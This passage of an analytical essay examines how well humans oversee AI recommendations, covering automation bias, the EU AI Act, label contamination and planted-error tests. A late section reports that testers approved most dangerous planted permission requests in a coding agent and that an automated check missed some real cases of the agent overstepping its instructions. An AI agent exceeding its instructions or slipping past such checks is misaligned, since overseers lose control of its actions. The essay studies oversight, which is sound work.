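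The experiment also did not compare insiders with outsiders, because every auditor in both groups came from outside the plant. If a reviewer's position includes who pays her, auditors under the old system were independent in name only. The same would be true of a consultant who audits a company's recruitment software and hopes to be hired again.

Unlike most people who review AI recommendations, the Gujarat auditors seem to have hidden problems they knew about, since their readings clustered just below a legal limit. The reform raised the share of known problems that they reported. A radiologist often doesn't know which of the classifier's outputs are wrong, and protecting her from her employer won't help her identify them. Back-checks of her work would also be harder to arrange, because a cancer that both she and the classifier missed may not appear for years, whereas an agency can measure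 a chimney's emissions again within weeks.

### What people on the inside can see

The argument for an inside reviewer is that she learns things about a system that an outsider could easily miss. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Every tool had high reported accuracy, but none met the managers' expectations when they tried it in practice. To find out why, the managers examined the labels that developers had used to train and test the tools. The labels gave experts' verdicts on each case but did not show how uncertain some of those verdicts were. Experts in the hospital dealt with that uncertainty through working methods that the tools did not reproduce.

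A validator with only the developer's test results would have judged all five tools accurate. The managers discovered the problem because they could try the tools on the hospital's own work and ask the people who did it. They worked for the hospital, not the companies that made the tools, and had not yet committed to using them. If they had been defending a purchase, they might have been slower to look for the cause. The study therefore supports giving reviewers close knowledge of the work, but not necessarily having them answer to someone with a stake in the system.

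Being close to the work doesn't ensure that people examine the AI's output either. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large US hospital where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologists' initial judgements without giving reasons, which left them less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements, by working out how its claims related to what they already knew. Those in the other two departments did not do this, and did not incorporate the results.

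All these radiologists worked inside the process that used the AI, so their position cannot explain why one department examined its output and two did not. The tasks and tools differed, and the departments may also have differed in how much time they had to investigate a disagreement. The research was a field study of how people work, so it can't establish whether the department that engaged with the AI made more accurate diagnoses. It suggests that an embedded evaluator needs time and a method for investigating disagreements, and that working in the right department isn't enough to provide them.

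An organisation could use both kinds of reviewer. Staff who work with the system could report suspicious outputs, and someone who does not answer to their manager could investigate those reports and check a random sample of the cases nobody questioned. The sample would catch some errors the staff had stopped noticing. The investigator would still need the power to suspend the system or at least demand a reply by a fixed date, which the reviewers at JPMorgan did not insist on.

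### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act covers two of the three conditions for effective challenge fairly well, namely competence, which should help overseers notice an error, and authority, which should help them correct it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

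Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the team that uses the system, or regulates what happens to her if she disagrees. A hospital could give a well-trained radiologist full authority to override the classifier, and her manager could still lower her performance rating whenever she overrode it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that human review can be a formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The Act's requirement of "support" could cover time and evidence, but the organisation decides how much of each is enough.

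Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent errors, since reminders to verify did not reduce them in Skitka's flight simulations.

The Act comes closest to requiring separate judgements in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where officials would be most likely to use such software.

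"Separately" is also a weaker requirement than it may seem. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, allow the two people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may operate the system. Both will normally have seen the match before they judge it, because their task is to verify it. They may also have the same manager and the same reasons to agree. The rule prevents one person's error from being enough to confirm a false match, but both people may make the same error.

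These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices.

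## Knowledge: when an override corrects an error and when it adds one

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent. Several kinds of knowledge can make a person competent, and each helps with a different sort of error. An evaluator may be skilled enough at the task to often be right without the system. She may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the system lacks. Or she may know how the system fails, for example that a classifier tends to mistake a loop in an artery for a dangerous swelling.

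Skill alone may not tell her when to override. In the example of 100 scans, if the radiologist overrode the classifier in all 38 disagreements, she would correct 14 errors and add 24, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. On a yes-or-no question, if she overrides a share *o* of recommendations and is right in a share *q* of those overrides, accuracy changes by

*o*(2*q* − 1).

A radiologist's overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A more skilled radiologist would be right in more of her disagreements with the system. Information the system lacks, or knowledge of its failures, could help a radiologist choose which disagreements to act on.

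### A fault in a child-welfare score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records on everyone involved to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

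*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in this tool to test whether staff could recognise wrong scores. Some database queries had returned zeros by mistake, so the tool could overlook part of a family's history. For 11,802 referrals in which staff had a choice, the study compared the score they saw with one recalculated later. Most scores were right or nearly right, but two cases with the same displayed score could have quite different recalculated scores. Staff who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated such cases at the same rate.

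Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have carried the mandatory label, however low its displayed score was.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly adjusted for the error only among the highest scores. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake and 34% of all cases that carried it.

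It is harder to know whether these overrides protected children, because the county does not know what it would have found in the cases it did not investigate. The recalculated score exists for every case, investigated or not, but it only measures what the tool would have predicted with the right inputs. Where staff did investigate, the results support their judgement. In the 11 to 15 range, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

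The recalculated score has another weakness. Some inputs had changed for ordinary reasons since the call, such as when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the decision to investigate could have influenced the score that the researchers used to judge that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the faulty queries did.

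The study is mainly a test of private information, which is unusual here because the tool was meant to have some of it. The fault hid some of the family's records from the tool, but staff could still open them. Staff had also heard the allegations, which the tool did not use. Because staff did not depend on the tool for their facts, they could correct individual scores without knowing that it was broken.

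The staff also took the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the cases that met the criteria for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool was introduced. They were embedded evaluators because they could see the score as they worked, but they had a separate source of evidence. A hospital or agency can preserve that kind of independence without hiding the recommendation.

After discussions with county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning to read the records before the tool existed helped these workers catch its errors. New staff who have always had a score might not develop the same habit. The researchers are also unsure whether the tool should display its inputs. If it had, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

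### Judges who used the wrong facts

Having extra facts does not guarantee better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a report with an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and they usually decided before the hearing. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

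When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85% whom the algorithm scored as safest. A judge therefore did not look worse merely because she was more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

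The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so judges on the same shift saw similar defendants on average. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate what that share would be if everyone below that score were released. The extension is short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

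On average, the judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points.

A calculation shows how judges could do worse than chance. They released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13, missed court or faced a new arrest. The extended line implies that about 15 would have done so if judges had released all 100. Only one or two of the 17 detained defendants would therefore have done so, a rate of around 9%. This estimate is very imprecise, but the rate should have been well above 15.9% if judges were detaining the riskiest people.

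These results assume that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, the one aim the law allows. A judge who cares most about violence might accept more missed court dates. But 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The other 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker group of judges to find out why. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers then built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from those facts alone. The stronger judges did better than the model's predictions of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. This suggests that the two groups differed mainly in how they used facts the algorithm did not use.

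Weaker judges were less likely than stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After an unrelated case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey about setting money bail, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

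Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the groups are uncertain because they depend on noisy estimates of performance. The contrast with the hotline is still informative, because officials in both settings knew things that the score did not reflect. The hotline staff's extra information included records that the tool's designers had chosen because they predicted risk, while the judges had a mix of useful and useless facts. An organisation that wants people to use private information may have to tell them which facts matter.

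A court could also reserve the power to override for people who use it well. Judges who did better in the first half of the period tended to do better in the second, so the differences were not all luck. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges individually. Years of experience did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but a court could hardly select judges on that basis alone.

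### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms that used an online test to assess applicants for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The test was useful, since workers stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced it. Retention mattered to the firms because half the workers left within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training.

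No one can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that if managers hired a yellow applicant over a green one only when they knew something useful, the managers who did so most often should have hired the best workers. For each of 445 managers, they divided the number of these exceptions by the number the manager could have made, given the applicants and vacancies. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time.

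This doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Some managers may have made a few good exceptions while others made many bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Among these, green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer when managers had chosen reds first, with the passed-over greens and yellows staying roughly 14% and 12% longer than those reds.

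These later hires are only a partial substitute for the missing outcomes, because most rejected applicants never got a job there and may have been weaker than those who did. The data also don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception. But the main result was similar where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely.

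Managers might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that frequent exceptions raised output per hour. They warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs or teams. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

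### Skill and the false alarm

Medical studies can test skill more directly, because experts can establish what a scan shows whether or not a reader acted on it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

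| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated 1, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| False alarms rated 1, with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Aneurysms found, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Specificity, without AI | 81% | 70% | 88% |
| Specificity, with AI | 66% | 79% | 94% |

The large fall from 63% to 23% includes lost confidence as well as wrong diagnoses. A reader who moved from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" still gave the right answer. Specificity, which treats only "likely" or "certain" aneurysms as errors, fell by 15 points among the inexperienced readers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their doubts still affected follow-up, since they recommended an MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms with AI and 9 without it.

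The same readers missed almost a third of the aneurysms by themselves and none with the software's help. Hiding the output would have protected them from the false alarms but left them with those misses. The trade-off could be less favourable in clinical use, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, so false alarms can easily outnumber real findings.

Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers were equally likely to dismiss the places where the software would raise a false alarm. They differed only after seeing the alarm. The very experienced readers may have been surer of their first impression, which would be skill at the task. Or they may have recognised the loops and small branches that such software tends to mistake for aneurysms, which would be closer to knowledge of how the system fails. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

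Each experience level had only three readers, so one unusual reader could account for much of a group's result. Kim and colleagues had also shown all nine readers five correct findings beforehand to build trust in the software, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. This preparation probably made the false alarms more persuasive than they would be to a reader who knew the software's record. The pattern is still plausible, because experience also partly protected readers in the mammography experiment with planted errors.

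A radiologist who knows that a finding is false may still not reject it. Two readers told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up the software's findings even when they doubted them. Better training would improve those readers' diagnoses more than their decisions about follow-up.

### Failures that one case does not reveal

An evaluator can know the task and the case well and still not realise that a system is discriminating. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises a European Commission experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own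 biases still influenced those decisions.

They may have followed both systems equally because they didn't notice the unfairness, or because they noticed it but didn't consider it a reason to object. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If they also do this when making decisions, teaching them how the system fails will have little effect unless the employer also tells them that fairness is a reason to override.

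Unfairness is also hard to notice one case at a time. Suppose a system rejects 40% of women and 30% of equally qualified men. Each rejection may look reasonable on its own, and a recruiter would need to see about 350 women and 350 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with an ordinary statistical test. Judging each applicant before seeing the recommendation would not solve this, because someone still has to add up the decisions. An analyst outside the team can do that as well as the recruiter can. The EU Policy Lab recommends monitoring outcomes continuously, setting clear rules on when to override, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

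The training that reduced commission errors in Skitka's flight simulations described the mistakes people make with automation in general. A radiologist might gain more from seeing 50 false alarms and 50 misses from the classifier she uses, because she could learn what those errors have in common. To test this, researchers could show these errors to one group of radiologists and 100 randomly chosen outputs to another, then check whether the first group overrides more wrong outputs without overriding more right ones.

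### When the evaluator knows nothing extra

Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested people who probably had little knowledge to add to the advice they received. They asked 292 participants to use short profiles to predict how well other students had done in a maths test. Participants could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. According to *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, the two recommendations were almost identical for each profile, and participants knew both sources were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it.

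Participants who had to accept the model's recommendations without changes chose to use the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the recommendations raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst recommendations, they tended to make smaller changes.

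The arithmetic of adjustments explains why this kind of oversight can do harm. Let *e* be the error in a recommendation and *a* the amount a person adds to it. The average squared error of the final prediction is

average of *e*² + average of *a*² + 2 × average of *ea*.

The second term is positive whenever she makes any adjustments. Her adjustments improve the prediction only if the third term is negative enough to outweigh it, so she has to lower the recommendations that are too high and raise those that are too low. If her adjustments are unrelated to the model's errors, the third term is zero and every adjustment adds noise. For example, if the model is typically off by 15 points and she makes unrelated adjustments of typically 8 points, the final predictions will typically be off by 17 points.

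The participants probably could not tell which predictions were far off. A student who does far better than expected looks ordinary in a short profile, so the model's prediction looks reasonable to a person reading the same profile. An employer might still want to allow adjustments if people would otherwise refuse to use a good model. It would have to weigh wider use of the model against the lost accuracy, and could limit the loss by capping how far people may adjust.

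Recording such a person's view before she sees the recommendation would not make it more useful. If the system already has all her evidence and weighs it correctly, her view adds nothing to the system's probability estimate, and the best rule for combining the two would ignore her. Asking her to judge first would also take longer and might encourage her to defend a guess. Moving her to another department would make her freer to disagree but would not give her a better reason to do so.

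However, real systems do not weigh all their evidence correctly, so a person can sometimes help without any private information. In Zöller and colleagues' study, physicians helped because they and the language models made different mistakes on the same written cases.

The Allegheny fault gives another reason to keep a person who normally adds nothing, because a system that has all her information may later lose some of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her overrides lower accuracy by 1 point while the system works properly and raise it by 20 points while its inputs are broken. Letting her override would improve average accuracy only if the inputs were broken more than about 5% of the time. Automatic checks for records that suddenly turn to zero might catch such a fault more cheaply, but only if someone had thought to look for it. An organisation that keeps people to catch faults nobody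 anticipated has to give them access to the original records and time to read them.

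## Measuring a system by the verdicts of people who saw its output

An organisation that uses people to catch a system's errors needs to know which outputs were wrong. Often it can only check them against a person's verdict on each case. If that person saw the output first, any error they accepted is counted as correct, so the organisation is partly checking the system against itself.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 scans, and radiologists who can see its output label them all. They confirm the 80 correct outputs, correct 10 of the 20 errors and accept the other 10. The classifier then matches the labels on 90 scans, so it appears to be 90% accurate. More generally, if the classifier is right in a share *m* of cases, and labellers accept a share *R* of its right outputs and a share *W* of its wrong ones, its measured accuracy is

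*mR* + (1 − *m*)*W*.

This is also the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. The hospital can't work back from 90% to 80% without knowing *W*, and the labels don't show which of the accepted outputs were wrong.

Such labels also understate changes in accuracy. If the classifier deteriorates from 80 correct scans to 70, and the radiologists still accept half its errors, its measured accuracy falls only 5 points, from 90% to 85%. The labels distort comparisons with other products too. A rival that is right on 85% of scans, with errors unrelated to the first classifier's, would match about 76.5 of the 90 correct labels and 1.5 of the 10 wrong ones. It would score 78% against the first classifier's 90%, so the hospital would keep the less accurate product.

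### Labels made with a language model's help

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a language model's suggestions change the labels people give, and how much the model's score changes as a result. They recruited 410 annotators. In the main experiment, the annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

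When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, the majority chose 40% of them. When they could, the majority chose 81 to 87%, depending on the format. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against the majority who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its labels were the same both times. Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison.

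The majority vote gave little protection because all five annotators had seen the same suggestions. All five agreed in choosing 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked unaided, and 38% when the form highlighted them. Researchers usually take such agreement as a sign of reliable labels, so the vote could even make the labels look more trustworthy. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided annotators found people basing their decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while those with GPT-4's text suggestions found it in 19.

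Some of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 may be deserved. The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators showed only low or moderate agreement, so their majority was also an unreliable standard. The suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked. The unaided labels could therefore understate GPT-4's accuracy and the assisted labels overstate it, and the experiment cannot establish where between the two figures its accuracy lies.

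In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with definite answers. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. The analysis covers seven tables per person, four of them paired with a wrong figure. The workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly.

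Their success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed below the table.

The acceptance rates Beck and colleagues report show how much these verdicts could inflate a model's score, although the study did not use them to score one. Suppose labellers accept all the correct outputs of the classifier that is right 80% of the time. If its errors were as easy to spot as swapped digits, labellers would also accept 18% of those, and the classifier would appear about 84% accurate. With errors as hard to spot as those of definition, they would accept 69%, raising its apparent accuracy to about 94%. The inflation is worst for errors that people struggle to notice, which are the ones an organisation most needs its evaluation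 to find.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't distinguish errors people accepted because of the suggestion from errors they would have made anyway. Many people would probably have struggled with the definitions even without suggestions. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but only someone who knew a particular accounting rule could tell, and just 21% of people judged it correctly.

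The same system would also tend to score higher with labellers who are enthusiastic about AI than with sceptics. Workers who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who are likely to favour AI, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves. They also warn that accepted errors can end up in the data used to train later models.

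### What a 95% agreement rate can mean

Organisations often report an agreement rate as evidence about the people, not the system. Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to score the risk that a domestic abuser will attack the same woman again, which influences how much protection she gets. Officers may raise a score they think is too low. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* identifies it as the source of this widely repeated figure. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm. Its audit relied on limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), but a later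 New York Times investigation also found a rate of about 95%.

The same override rate could result from a good tool or an inattentive officer. The table shows three invented situations, each with 5 overrides in 100 cases.

| | Tool right | Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that add an error | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful officer | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
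| Weaker tool, officer who overrides only the clearest errors | 80 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Weaker tool, officer who overrides at random | 80 | 1 | 4 | 77 |

In the formula, the agreement rate is one number that depends on three unknowns, *m*, *R* and *W*. Agreement can also be high by chance when most cases get the same answer. By late 2024, VioGén rated about 85% of the women in more than 100,000 active cases as facing little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If officers also rated 85% of the women as facing little risk, but for reasons unrelated to the tool's, the two would still agree on whether a woman faced little risk in about 75% of cases.

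Individual outcomes aren't enough to judge a system. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. Even a count of attacks would be hard to interpret, because women with high scores get more protection. If a patrol prevents an attack, the high score that prompted the patrol looks like a false alarm.

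### Comparing agreement with and without the recommendation

An agreement rate is more informative if we know how often people would have agreed without seeing the recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, measured this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. Each person worked in two of three conditions, assigned at random: no recommendation, a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4 without reasons, or one with written reasons. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

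| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners who did not see it | Screeners who saw it | Screeners who saw it with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Unaided screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, so seeing its recommendation and reasons together raised agreement by 21 points, to 75%. Without that baseline, the 75% could mean that screeners mostly deferred to GPT-4 or that they mostly shared its opinion. The baseline also shows that they shared little of its opinion to begin with. GPT-4 passed 42% of the proposals and unaided screeners passed 68%, so unrelated decisions would have matched about 47% of the time, not far below the 54% observed.

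The increase in agreement does not show whether the decisions improved, since nobody knows for certain which proposals deserved to pass. Lane and colleagues used outside judges' ratings as a partial check. In their working paper, screeners who saw only a recommendation chose better proposals than those who also saw reasons or those who worked unaided. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with recommendations did better than unaided screeners. Neither version finds that adding reasons improved on the recommendation alone.

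Yet the written reasons increased compliance when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as its overall quality. Unaided screeners agreed with only 24% of those rejections. The recommendation alone raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons raised it by about 32. An organisation that judged the reasons by agreement would have considered them a success.

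### Testing the evaluator

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests; an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, so an attentive user might also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would notice a harmful one. Planted errors test directly whether people notice when a system is wrong.

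Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own code, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Even with these limitations, the experiment is much more informative than the 97% figure, and such a low refusal rate makes it unlikely that the testers were reading carefully.

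Planted errors take preparation and some of the evaluator's time, and the organisation has to make sure they do no harm. The testers' approval never caused anything dangerous to run. A hospital could insert an old scan with a known diagnosis and a false output, then remove it from the list before anyone acted on it.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the system's real errors. In the emissions task, people caught 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of errors of definition, so the measured catch rate would have depended on which kind was planted. Tests of software have the same problem. Anthropic's earlier post reports that its automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The kinds of action differed, but the artificial test alone would have made the check look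 too reliable.

Planting many errors could also make people more suspicious than usual. Beck and colleagues found no sign of this when the first three figures were all wrong, though their task had only ten tables. The screening radiologists who read a set in which half the women had cancer did seem to become more willing to flag images.

Having people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output avoids the problem of artificial errors, because the cases and the system's mistakes are real. It also supplies the baseline that the VioGén figure lacks. With 400 scans and reliable verdicts, a hospital could estimate a classifier's accuracy to within about four percentage points if the classifier is right 80% of the time. This would take 400 extra readings, or more if a reliable verdict requires several people to read each scan.

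Such a sample is a poor way to study rare errors. If the classifier were wrong on 2% of scans, 400 scans would contain about 8 errors, too few to estimate how often radiologists accept them. Measuring that rate to within ten points might require nearly 100 errors, and so almost 5,000 scans. Planting 100 errors would give the same precision with much less work. The hospital could use the unaided sample to estimate how often the classifier makes errors, and planted errors to estimate how often its staff notice them.

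In either kind of test, the organisation should report separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Half the workers in the emissions experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than the other workers did, but their overall accuracy was about the same (68% compared with 66%). Overall accuracy alone would have hidden this difference, which would matter a great deal if accepting a wrong figure were much worse than rejecting a right one. Anthropic's experiment with testers gives only one of the two rates, because the company does not report how often the same people refused harmless commands.

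The main drawback of these rates is that they require a trustworthy answer for every case in the sample. They also can't separate deference from errors a radiologist would have made alone. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs an unaided reading of the same scan. The radiologist can't read it afresh once she has seen the output, so this reading should ideally come from several comparable radiologists.

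### When better decisions make worse measurements

A hospital may have good reasons to show radiologists the output and still need other people to judge the scans without it. In the example at the start of this section, the radiologists' labels were right on 90 scans. Suppose they would have been right on 70 without the output. Patients are better off with the assisted readings, but measuring the classifier against those readings overstates its accuracy by 10 points, and the hospital can't tell the size of that error from the readings alone.

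The unaided labels are also misleading if the hospital treats them as the truth. If the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the two agree on 62 scans, so an 80% accurate classifier appears to be 62% accurate. But the hospital can correct this figure if it knows the radiologists' own accuracy, *h*. On a yes-or-no question,

*m* = (agreement rate − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1),

which gives (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 80%. The assisted labels allow no such correction without a separate estimate of how many errors the radiologists accepted.

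The correction is reliable only if the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If both were wrong on 12 scans instead of 6, they would agree on 74, and the formula would return an impossible 110%. It is safer to start with more accurate unaided verdicts, such as those of a specialist panel like the five who set the standard for the chest X-rays, or to use a later test that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the scan.

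The hospital can do this without withholding the output in ordinary work. One radiologist can see the output while treating the patient, and another can read a random sample of the same scans without it. If the second radiologist finds a bleed that the first missed, the hospital can still act on it. The sample has to include scans on which the first radiologist and the classifier agreed, because the classifier errors she accepted are among them.

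A judge-first workflow collects an unaided verdict on every case as part of normal work. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe document-review software that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then displays the two side by side. They did not test how this affects reviewers. Hurried first verdicts would be a poor standard for judging the system, but an organisation could check for them by comparing a sample of first verdicts with those of people who never see the AI's output.
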